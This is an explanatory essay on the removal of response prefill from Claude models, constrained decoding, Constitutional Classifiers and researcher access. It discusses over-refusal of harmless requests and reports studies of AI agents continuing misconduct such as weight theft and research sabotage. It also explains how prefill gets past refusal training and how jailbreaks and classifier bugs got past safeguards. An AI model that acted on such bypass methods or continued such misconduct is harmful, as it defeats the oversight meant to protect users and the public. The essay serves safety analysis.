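The model should return `Alder desk lamp", "price": 34.50}`, which the program joins to the opening. But the prefill controls only the start of the reply. The model may write the price as the text "£34.50" where the shop's software needs a number, or add a sentence after the closing brace, which makes the parser fail.

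With structured outputs, the customer sends a schema, which is a description of the fields that a valid reply must contain:

```
schema = {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name":  {"type": "string"},
    "price": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["name", "price"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
record = parse(ask(task, format=schema))
```

This rules out both errors. The model can still return 42, the old price, because the schema fixes the value's type but doesn't check whether the value is correct. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the feature doesn't support minimum or maximum values either, so the shop's own software has to catch a negative price. The JSON can also be incomplete if the reply reaches its length limit.

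Errors in the values are common. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test with three models, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by at most 3.3 percentage points. It raised the share of valid replies for two Gemini models but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, so enforcement doesn't guarantee valid replies.

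Anthropic suggests first asking for the format in plain words, and says newer models can reliably match complex schemas, especially if the software retries after a failure. If a model returned valid JSON 84% of the time and each attempt were independent, one retry would raise the rate to 97.4% and a second to 99.6%. Retries won't help if the model fails on the same input every time.

### How constrained decoding works

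Structured outputs rely on constrained decoding. The provider's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can come next. The model computes the probability of each next token as usual. The software then sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, which researchers call masking, and scales up the rest so that they add to one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule roughly as follows:

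p(next token | text so far, grammar) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × 1[token is valid]

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the supplier had written "price on request". After `"price": `, the model might give 90% of its probability to a quotation mark, to begin the text "on request", 6% to `null`, JSON's word for a missing value, 3% to the digit 0 and 1% to the digit 4. The schema above allows only a number, so the software masks the quotation mark and `null`. This raises the probability of 0 to 75% and of 4 to 25%, and the shop's database gets an invented price. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small models, calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema". If the schema also allowed `null`, the model would choose it 60% of the time. Anthropic limits a request to 16 fields that accept more than one type, so a developer can't allow `null` in every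 field of a large schema.

Masking affects the model's first token too. A schema for a JSON object requires an opening brace, so neither a masked reply nor a prefilled one can open with an apology. But a customer who prefills can write a whole sentence of agreement for the model to continue, while under a schema the model fills in the values itself and can use a text field to say that it won't help. The customer does choose the schema's field names and can restrict a field to certain values, but this puts far fewer of the customer's words into the reply than a prefill can.

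Anthropic adds two safeguards that masking alone wouldn't provide. If Claude refuses for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the customer receives a reply that is marked as a refusal and may not fit the format. The grammar also doesn't apply to Claude's reasoning, so the model can reason about the request without that constraint before it starts the formatted reply.

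### What a required format does to accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a required format lowers accuracy, and about whether the request or the mask is more to blame. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while the mask accounted for only 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three open-weight models. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. The mask then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

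Both teams found that the mask lowered Qwen3-8B's scores only slightly or moderately. The request lowered them by about eight points in JSON in Lee and colleagues' tests, but by at most 3.4 points in the other team's. The teams used different tasks and prompts, so these results don't clearly contradict each other. The result for Llama is a good reason for developers to test the exact model they plan to use.

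Newer commercial models seem to lose less. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better in JSON than in free text in Lee and colleagues' tests. But Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a huge loss for the same Haiku model on harder maths problems. Fan also tested what happened when the model reasoned in ordinary text first and converted the solution to JSON afterwards:

| Model | Free text | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning first, JSON afterwards |
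|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Fan's JSON instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step. Much of Haiku's loss in accuracy came from replies that hit the length limit. Fan also tested GPT-4o-mini with the provider's JSON mode, which only requires valid JSON. Accuracy was 51%, compared with 60% for free text, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. An ordinary extraction task is probably more like this simpler test than the one with the long instructions.

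Strong models can still lose a little accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability. Opus 4.7's score on competition maths fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

Letting models reason before answering recovered most of the loss in tests by Fan and by Lee and colleagues. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models reasoned freely about a letter puzzle before answering in JSON, and the mask then raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The gains were mostly smaller than the reported margins of error, but there was no sign of harm. The newest Claude models can reason before they answer, and the grammar doesn't constrain that reasoning, so they should lose little accuracy. Developers shouldn't add a field for step-by-step reasoning to the schema, though, because Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse to fill it.

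All of these comparisons are with free text. A prefilled brace also makes a model answer in JSON straight away, so a developer who moves from prefill to structured outputs probably already had much of this penalty. The move adds only the penalty from the mask, which was small for most models and severe for a few.

### Schemas that are too large, new or unavailable

Structured outputs work less well on big documents. *ExtractBench* (2026) covers the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which accepts only part of the standard schema language. On American companies' financial filings, with a schema of 369 fields, none of the replies was valid, with or without the structured mode. Prefill wouldn't have solved that either, because it would have supplied an opening brace and the model would still have had to fill in the same 369 fields.

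Prefill has an advantage in speed. The first request with a new schema has to wait while the server builds the grammar, which AWS says can take about 90 seconds on Bedrock. Anthropic keeps a finished grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so a company that extracts the same two fields all day will hardly notice the delay. Software that creates a different schema for every customer will wait for each new one. Anthropic also adds text explaining the format to each request, and the customer pays for that text.

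Before structured outputs, developers could also get a fixed format by describing a tool whose inputs were the fields they wanted, then forcing the model to call it. Claude Fable 5 accepted forced calls, but Fable 5.1 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic made the same change in Opus 5.5. Developers can still offer the tool, tell Claude to use it and turn on strict tool use, which applies a grammar to the tool's inputs. The routing service OpenRouter also recommends prompt instructions, or structured outputs for extracting JSON.

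Strict tool use guarantees that a call has the right form, but not that the model makes one. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini used an optional tool on only 8 of 100 maths problems. When Fan forced the call, the model skipped its reasoning and its accuracy fell to 10%. Losing forced calls may therefore matter little for hard questions, but developers also lose a dependable method for simple extraction, where the answer is already in the text.

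Some customers have fewer options still:

- Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs or strict tools on Claude Fable models. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells them to rely on instructions alone.
- Anthropic lists structured outputs on Amazon Bedrock only for an older integration that covers models up to Opus 4.6. Bedrock customers get Opus 5.5 through the newer one. (AWS customers can also reach the model through Anthropic's own platform on AWS, which does support the feature.)
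- On Google's cloud, an administrator has to enable the feature, since Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes it as off by default. The same guide still tells customers that Claude will continue a final assistant message, although the three models it lists as supported all reject one.

The developers' complaint is strongest for customers of the newest models who cannot use structured outputs, the recommended alternative to prefill. They can only ask for the format they want in the prompt and check the result.

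### Single labels and unwanted preambles

To sort emails into "complaint", "order" and "other", a developer could prefill "Category:" and limit the reply to a token or two, which left room only for the label. Anthropic now recommends a schema or tool with a field that accepts only the listed labels. This works better in one respect, because a prefill didn't stop the model from inventing a fourth label. Anthropic warns that the returned label may differ in capitalization, so the software should ignore case.

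The replacement for prefill can cost more. Output on Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens, so a million one-token labels would cost $20, not counting input. If the model reasoned for 100 tokens before each label, the bill would be $2,020. Claude may skip reasoning on questions this easy, and developers can choose a cheaper model, but they can't force a one-token answer from Opus 5.5 as they could with a prefill on older models.

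Skipping a preamble is the easiest use of prefill to replace. A developer can tell the model in the system prompt to skip it, and if that occasionally fails, the reply includes a line of unwanted text. The model can also put its answer between two tags, so that the software keeps only what is between them.

### Continuing an interrupted reply

When a long reply is cut off, a developer with prefill can send the unfinished text back as the last assistant turn, and the model continues from exactly where it stopped, even mid-word. No replacement does this as neatly. Anthropic advises customers to quote the last words in a user message, and they can also keep the unfinished reply in the conversation so that the model still has everything it wrote. But the model then writes a new reply, which may begin with a remark about continuing or repeat earlier text, as happened to the OpenAI customer who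 tried a "Continue" message.

The other option is to generate the reply again from the start. Fable 5.1 can write up to 128,000 tokens in a reply, at $50 per million. If the connection drops after 100,000 tokens, producing them again costs $5 and takes a long time. Retrying a short reply costs almost nothing, and Anthropic recommends it where users won't notice the delay.

Structured outputs make interruptions harder to repair. Most programs can't use an unfinished JSON object, and a new structured reply has to start a new object. Anthropic advises retrying with a higher length limit.

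### Characters and reminders

For role-play, developers prefilled the character's name in brackets at the start of each reply. Anthropic claimed that this helped keep the model in character even in long and complex conversations, especially when the system prompt also set a role. Its current migration advice doesn't cover role-play. The nearest substitute is its general advice to set a role in the system prompt. Anthropic says even one sentence there makes a difference, but developers already did this alongside the bracketed name. Anthropic gives no measurements for either method, so it's unclear how much a game or companion app loses without prefill.

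Developers of agents, programs that let a model work through many steps, prefilled reminders because after fifty steps the original instructions are a long way back in the text. A prefilled note such as "I must not change the tests" puts the rule right before the model's next words, phrased as its own intention. Anthropic suggests moving these notes to the user's turn, letting the model fetch them with a tool, or adding them when the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. A reminder in the user's turn is nearly as close to the reply as a prefilled one, so the main loss is the first-person phrasing. Anthropic's advice includes no test of whether that phrasing ever mattered.

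### What broke after Claude 4.6

A developer adopting a new model also has to find every place in the code that depends on the old behaviour. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had removed prefill with "No deprecation period, just gone", and that replacing prefills scattered across a large codebase wasn't a quick job. The complaint is a little harsh, since older models still accepted prefill and nobody's software failed until they switched, but customers who wanted the better model had to replace their prefills first.

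Some of the software that failed wasn't meant to prefill anything. jcbjoe, a user of the voice-agent toolkit Pipecat, reported that the program crashed when Claude 4.6 models used a tool. The makers of LiveKit, another toolkit, had avoided the same problem by adding a blank message to the end of the request. On Google's developer forum, *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model* describes being able to chat with Claude normally but getting the prefill error when asking it to create a file. Switching to Gemini fixed it. Agno described the problem in its own toolkit as "silent failures or malformed requests", which are harder to track down than a crash. These reports don't show how many customers were affected.

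ProAndMax's solution was a small package that removes the prefill from a request and adds an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to begin with exactly those words. ProAndMax says the output is the same, and for an opening brace it usually will be. But the model now produces the opening itself, so it can decline to use those words. In the probability formula, the product again includes the factors for the first k tokens, along with any effect safety training had on them. A developer who used prefill to prevent refusals will notice the difference, though one extracting names won't.

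### Steering round needless refusals

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. A model may lecture a fraud team that wants a scam email summarised, or refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous when the nurse is trying to avoid it. Prefilling the start of an answer makes such a refusal unlikely. Anthropic's older guide gives a mild example, in which the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, a question a model might decline to answer. The developer prefills a statement that an AI has no favourite, followed by a choice of green, so the model only has to explain the choice.

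Prefill lets a developer correct a mistaken refusal. For example, a model may refuse to write a summary for a fraud team because it doesn't know what the team will use it for. Such a refusal protects nobody and makes the product look broken. The developer has also agreed to the provider's rules and can be held responsible for what the product does.

A prefill makes the model less likely to refuse, whether or not the refusal would have been right, without giving it any evidence that the request is harmless. This is also how it helps people misuse the model. The provider can't tell which customers are correcting a mistaken refusal, and a misuser would call the refusal needless too.

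A well-meaning developer who uses prefill can also weaken the model's protection against misuse by the app's users. Suppose users of a medical app ask 10,000 questions a day, and the model wrongly refuses 50 and rightly refuses 10. The developer then prefills every reply with a helpful opening. If the model goes back to refusing in only 5% of these 60 cases, like Model A in the earlier example, the app will answer nearly all of the 50 harmless questions but also, on average, 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones.

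Anthropic advises developers to replace prefill with a clear explanation of the request in the user message. This is safer than prefill because it gives the model a reason to answer and leaves it able to refuse. Someone planning misuse can invent an explanation, but the model can still doubt it. Whether this method is good enough for honest developers depends on how often Claude still refuses them, and Anthropic doesn't give a rate in its migration advice.

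On the newest models, separate safety classifiers cause some refusals, so a better explanation may not prevent them. Anthropic suggests sending the declined request to another model, and can do this automatically. That gives the nurse a second chance at an answer without letting the developer prefill the reply.

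## The case for allowing prefill behind output classifiers

Safety classifiers give a provider an argument for keeping prefill. A prefill gets past the model's training to refuse, but it doesn't switch off a second model that reads the reply and can stop it. The classifiers on Anthropic's newest models can also block a nurse's question, however well the nurse explains it.

Someone at Anthropic made this argument in reply to Sanders, in a LessWrong discussion that evhub had opened. The reply said the company allowed prefill partly because "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". The writer may have been evhub himself, who is Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic. He had told readers he probably wouldn't answer them, to avoid revealing anything private, but the reply begins "I can say now", which would fit if his employer had just published its work.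 Hubinger's profile states that his comments don't represent Anthropic's positions, so if he wrote the reply, it is an insider's explanation and not company policy.

The reply almost certainly dates from early February 2025, soon after Anthropic announced the classifiers. Abhinav Pola, responding to it, wrote about the company's public demo as if it were still running, and according to Willison the demo was due to end on 10 February.

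### How a classifier stops a reply

To build a classifier, Anthropic starts with a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes questions about both allowed and blocked content, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains a language model on the results to serve as the classifier.

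The output classifier gives a score after every token of the reply. The score estimates the probability that the whole reply, once finished, will be harmful:

score at token t = p(finished reply is harmful | first t tokens)

Training penalises the classifier at each position for a score far from the correct label for the finished text, so it learns to recognise a harmful reply early. When the score passes a threshold, the server stops sending text. If the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.81, the customer receives the first three sentences and perhaps part of the fourth. A lower threshold would stop harmful replies sooner but would also interrupt more harmless ones.

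The classifier scores only the text and doesn't take into account who wrote each token, so it gives a prefilled reply the same score as an identical reply written by the model.

The provider has to show the classifier the prefill as well as the continuation, because a continuation that starts in the middle of a sentence can look harmless without the words before it.

Prefill can still increase the number of harmful replies that get through, because more of them reach the classifier. In the earlier example, Model A gave harmful answers to 1.9% of harmful requests without a prefill and 95% with one. If a classifier caught 95% of harmful answers in both cases, the rates would fall to about 0.1% and 4.75%, so the prefilled rate would still be fifty times as high. The classifier would have to catch 98% to bring the prefilled rate down to 1.9%, the rate with neither a prefill nor a classifier.

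Supporters of prefill can reply that a determined misuser already has other ways past the model's refusals. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts. If other jailbreaks work 86% of the time, prefill adds only slightly to the number of harmful replies the classifier has to catch.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic's first large test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending between 3,000 and 7,500 hours by its estimate. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. An answer counted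 if it contained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too high a rate for a commercial product.

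One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The safeguard therefore also depends on the software that acts on the classifier's score.

The second version used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons only. Anthropic ran automated tests on it with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, including methods absent from its training. It blocked more than 95% of the attempts and increased compute by 23.7%, with only a small rise in refusals. People actively trying to get past this version might have succeeded more often than the fixed set of attempts did.

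### The 2026 successor

Anthropic published a stronger system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. Testers had found two weaknesses in the older design, which screened the request and the reply separately. Some attacks scattered a harmful request in pieces, and others made the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. These attacks also made the model less useful. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

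The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This should suit prefill, since the classifier can assess the continuation alongside everything the customer sent.

Anthropic measured each version by how often testers found a high-risk vulnerability, which it defined as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs in the table are relative to the older system and are calculated from the ratios Anthropic reports.

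| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (request and reply screened separately) | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 1.5 |
| Two stages: a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.28 |
| Final system: two stages with probes | Lowest rate of the four | Lowest of the four | About 0.04 |

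The probes in the final system work much like the one Kwon used. They need almost no extra compute because they read activations the guarded model has already computed. If the older system increased compute by 23.7%, the final one would increase it by about 1%. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial alongside the live service.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The counts in the table are small, and the older design and the exchange classifier guarded different Claude models, so the comparison is approximate. Skilled testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

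### Did anyone test prefill?

There is little public evidence on prefill itself. Anthropic's account of the techniques participants tried in the first bounty lists role-play, gradual escalation over many turns, encoded text and others, but not prefill. The headline results for the 2026 system don't include a separate figure for prefilled replies either. Anthropic may have tested prefill privately before someone there called the classifiers robust.

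Anthropic acknowledges that its 2025 tests used a chatbot with preset questions, which left open how well the classifiers would work in other settings. Customers use prefill through the API, where they can also send long invented conversations and run thousands of requests automatically.

Pola raised a similar objection to the reply. He wrote that the public demo seemed to allow only one turn of prefill, while real attackers typically invent hundreds. He was fairly convinced that defences against this would improve, but doubted that the demo had collected a representative sample of jailbreaks. The bounty results partly address his objection, because many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges, was not among the successful attacks. The demo may have gone less well, since Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one universal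 jailbreak in a bug bounty and the 2025 paper reports none.

### Harms the classifiers don't cover

Anthropic built the classifiers for a narrow purpose. Its Responsible Scaling Policy allows it to deploy more capable models only if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Jailbreaks get around those safeguards, and Anthropic hoped the classifiers would solve that problem. It says its protections focus particularly on weapons that could cause mass casualties.

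The model's own training is therefore the only safeguard when a customer prefills the reply to a request for a scam email. The same is true for malicious code, which Do requested when testing prefill, unless the provider runs another classifier for that subject. Model A would still answer 95% of prefilled requests about fraud if it ran behind a weapons classifier.

A provider could write a constitution for fraud or hacking, since the method works for any subject that people can describe in rules, but wider coverage can cause more false refusals. In 2025, a classifier covering all four kinds of weapon wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, while the one for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the false refusal rate. The 2026 system had a far lower rate, so wider coverage may be practical. But false refusals are harder to avoid for fraud than for chemical weapons,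 because many fraud teams need help with scam emails and their requests look much like the scammers' own, whereas few innocent customers need help purifying a nerve agent.

Counting only universal jailbreaks also leaves a gap within the subjects the classifiers do cover. Anthropic chose this standard because a novice building a weapon needs accurate help at many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an expert who needs help with only one step wouldn't need a universal jailbreak. The choice disappointed Willison, because a jailbreak that works on only some questions would still reveal a worrying weakness.

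The US government seems to have taken a narrow jailbreak seriously. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. Willison reports that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Mythos, and described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially "narrow, non-universal". Anthropic had already stopped accepting prefill on its new models, so the attacker probably didn't use prefill.

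Classifiers also can't protect an open-weight model that someone runs privately, because the classifier is a separate program on the provider's server and a person who downloads the model has no reason to install one. But a company such as Groq could screen the replies of the open-weight models it hosts, which would stop misusers who lack the hardware to run large models themselves.

A classifier is also much harder for outsiders to check than a ban on prefill, because collecting the evidence for Anthropic's classifiers took thousands of hours of attempted attacks. If a rival claimed that its classifiers made prefill safe, other companies would have little way to verify this, so the agreement Sanders wanted would be harder to maintain.

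### Why Anthropic dropped prefill anyway

In January 2026, Anthropic published stronger classifiers that use less compute, and a few weeks later it released Opus 4.6 without prefill. It kept using classifiers on newer models. Anthropic has not reported that the classifiers failed against prefill, although the removal might suggest that they had.

The two decisions are consistent. A classifier reduces the harm that comes with prefill, but it gives a company no reason to offer prefill. Once Anthropic believed that most customers no longer needed it, even modest remaining drawbacks could justify removing it. Those might include misuse in subjects the classifiers don't cover and the work of supporting prefill on models that always reason before they answer.

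The removal is evidence against the idea that strong classifiers are enough to make a company keep prefill. It is much weaker evidence about a provider whose customers still depend on prefill, for instance to resume long replies after a dropped connection. That provider would have to decide whether the convenience was worth the extra fraud and malicious code, since a weapons classifier would not stop either.

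## The case for limiting access to vetted researchers and customers

A provider could refuse prefill on its public API but allow it for people it has vetted, under an agreement about what they may do with it. Safety researchers have the strongest case for such an exception.

### What researchers do with the access

One kind of test checks whether a model will continue misconduct it has apparently already begun. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran one on 500 synthetic records of AI agents doing things like stealing a model's weights or sabotaging research. (Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, the government body that tests advanced models.) They cut off each record during the misconduct, gave it to the tested model as its own history, and had another model grade the tested model's next message. GPT-5.2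 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Models acknowledged less often that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%.

Prefill can also draw out information that a model withholds. Suppose a company's researchers want to know whether a model has learned to avoid criticising its maker. The model may change the subject if they ask directly, but if they write the start of the criticism, the model's continuation can show what it would have left out.

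Researchers also use prefill to measure how firm a model's refusals are, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama. Providers run such tests on their own models. For example, Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on "jailbreak and prefill susceptibility".

### What a public ban takes away

A ban on prefilling the final turn limits outside researchers less than these uses suggest. In the misconduct test, the model writes a new message after an invented history, so Wang and colleagues could run it on GPT-5.2 even though OpenAI doesn't allow prefill. This weakens the LessWrong commenter's objection to removing prefill, at least if the commenter was worried about losing research, because much of that research needs only an edited history. The ban does rule out tests that start partway through a reply or the model's reasoning.

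For those tests, Wang and colleagues had to search for models that still accept prefill. They tried 75 combinations of model and host, covering 14 developers, using harmless unfinished sentences much like the Canberra test. Only 23 combinations continued the sentence in all three trials, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3, both reached through OpenRouter. After the researchers dropped models whose answers were too inconsistent to study, eight remained. None came from OpenAI, and the newest Claude model was Opus 4.5.

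Open-weight models are a partial substitute. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers, and seven mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One said that the models their group could easily run in-house would be "completely inadequate" for some projects. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so they are now better substitutes for studying a general phenomenon. But researchers who want to know how Claude behaves still can't find out by testing Llama.

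### Access under agreement

Bucknall and Trager sort the access that researchers need into five categories:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the replies
- fine-tuning the model
- inspecting its internals
- modifying its internals
- "meta" access, such as information about training data or a family of related models

Prefill has no category of its own but fits best under sampling, the shallowest one, because the customer still only sends and reads text. It reveals nothing about the model's parameters. To limit it to vetted users, the provider would need little more than a list of accounts exempt from its check on message order.

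The interviews suggest that access shapes what people study. Seven of the 12 researchers, all mainly academics, said access could decide whether a project went ahead. Bucknall and Trager also reviewed 66 safety papers. Of the 37 from private companies, 26 relied on models the researchers had internal access to, compared with one of the 18 from universities.

One proposal is to grant access in tiers. Many researchers would get shallow access, and the more sensitive kinds would go only to people who had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements. Each project would get the minimum access it needed, and researchers might have to show that their security was good enough. A board independent of the company's research could weigh the costs and benefits case by case.

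Bucknall and Trager worried mainly that access would help others copy a model or build dangerous ones. The danger with prefill is that the model writes something harmful, so an agreement would need rules on which subjects a researcher may test and how to store harmful answers. The provider would also want to log the requests.

The same arrangement could cover ordinary customers. A bank's fraud team that keeps getting needless refusals could state its purpose and accept logging, and it would lose access if it broke the terms. This works best for internal tools. If the developer of the medical app in the earlier example got prefill for every reply, the provider would have vetted the developer but not the app's 10,000 users.

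It is unclear whether any provider now lets outside evaluators use prefill on a model whose public users can't, or on what terms. Some evaluators have had other kinds of special access. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), UK AISI tested a version of Opus 4.5 before its release and could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, but not GPT-5's. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Google DeepMind as saying it gave outside testers "the ability to turn down or turn off safety filters". That is probably at least as sensitive as prefill, so a company willing to allow it would have little reason to withhold prefill from the same testers.

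### When the model notices the inserted text

Special access is less useful if the model can detect that someone else wrote its words, an ability Wang and colleagues call prefill awareness. They measured detection, which is whether a model reports inserted text when asked, and resistance, which is whether its continuation moves from the inserted position back to its usual answer.

The researchers measured this with trivial preferences rather than misconduct, since a model that refuses to continue a theft may simply object to theft. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, such as whether a weekend in the countryside beats one in the city, and 1,527 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. In the main test, the inserted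 text argued for the option the model had always rejected.

The researchers inserted the text in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** the start of the model's reasoning, broken off mid-sentence.
- **Reply:** about 25 words of the answer itself, also broken off.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete invented answer, after which the user asks for a final choice.

They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and made it answer at once, without reasoning. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

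| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Not detected, but went back to its own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned a reply it had written, a false positive rate of 0%. The last two columns show that detecting inserted text and resisting it are largely separate. Opus often went along with a prefilled reply and recognised the insertion afterwards. When an earlier turn was invented, it often changed its answer without suspecting anything. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across the eight models (0.08).

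Detection rates also vary widely by model and method. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the tampered reasoning. Opus detected 95% of it with the most helpful prompting. When the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus's normal answers to imitate, detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. A careful evaluator can apparently hide a prefill, at least from these models.

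Vetted researchers might also benefit from better access. The API didn't let the researchers write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put imitation reasoning inside a tag in the visible reply. When Opus explained why it thought someone had tampered with its reasoning, it pointed to odd structure 97% of the time, mostly the tag. A provider could remove this clue by letting vetted researchers write into the hidden reasoning.

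### Results with agents

Opus 4.5 labeled 88% of the misconduct records as not its own work, a much higher figure. This is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no genuine records of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so they couldn't check how often it would label those the same way.

For harmless tasks, the researchers did have genuine records: 17,835 transcripts of software repairs, agent work and ordinary chat. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model correctly claims its own work and how often it correctly disowns other models' work, so guessing gives 50%. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on software repairs and 52% on chat, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on repairs and 74% on chat. Changing the wording shifted the scores, sometimes by more than 20 points.

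Some of the models' clues had little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs. The testing software had also added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that the model under test could see but the researchers' transcript viewer didn't show. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's rate on chat records by 24 points.

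Models seldom mention unprompted that their earlier replies have been replaced. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models only to continue. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only models that ever remarked on the replacement, and they did so rarely.

### Why this weakens tests that depend on prefill

Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 misconduct records as someone else's and stops the misconduct in all of them. It takes the other 20 for its own and stops the misconduct in only 10. The evaluator records good behaviour in 90% of cases, but the rate is 50% when the model believes the misconduct is its own, which is the case the test is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues warn that this could lead developers to overestimate how well-behaved their models are.

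The problem is much smaller for tests of refusals. A misuser who prefills a reply faces the same model as the researcher, so if the model recognises the prefill and refuses, that is part of the protection being tested. (The researcher should still imitate the model's style, since a clever misuser might.)

There is also some evidence that good behaviour doesn't depend on noticing the insertion. The researchers repeated the preference test with 331 questions about ethics and topics such as seeking power. When they tampered with its reasoning, Opus 4.5 went back to its own position 87% of the time, compared with 49% on the trivial questions. Its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell to 53%, close to chance. It treated the inserted position as a leading question or as its own mistake.

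The study weakens the argument that researchers need prefill to learn what a model would do after real misconduct, since the results may be unreliable even with full access. But researchers also need prefill to measure how often a model recognizes that a reply was prefilled. Wang and colleagues want developers to track this ability in their leading models, and outsiders could check the results only if they could prefill those models too.

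### Objections to vetting

Under vetting, the provider decides who gets access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). If a government institute that had worked with the company before can be turned down, a doctoral student has little assurance of access. Access can also shrink without warning. In June, Fortune (2026) reported an outcry over limits on what Claude Fable 5 would do for AI developers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained of having his access "rug pulled". According to Willison, Anthropic apologised for making the limits invisible and called that "the wrong tradeoff".

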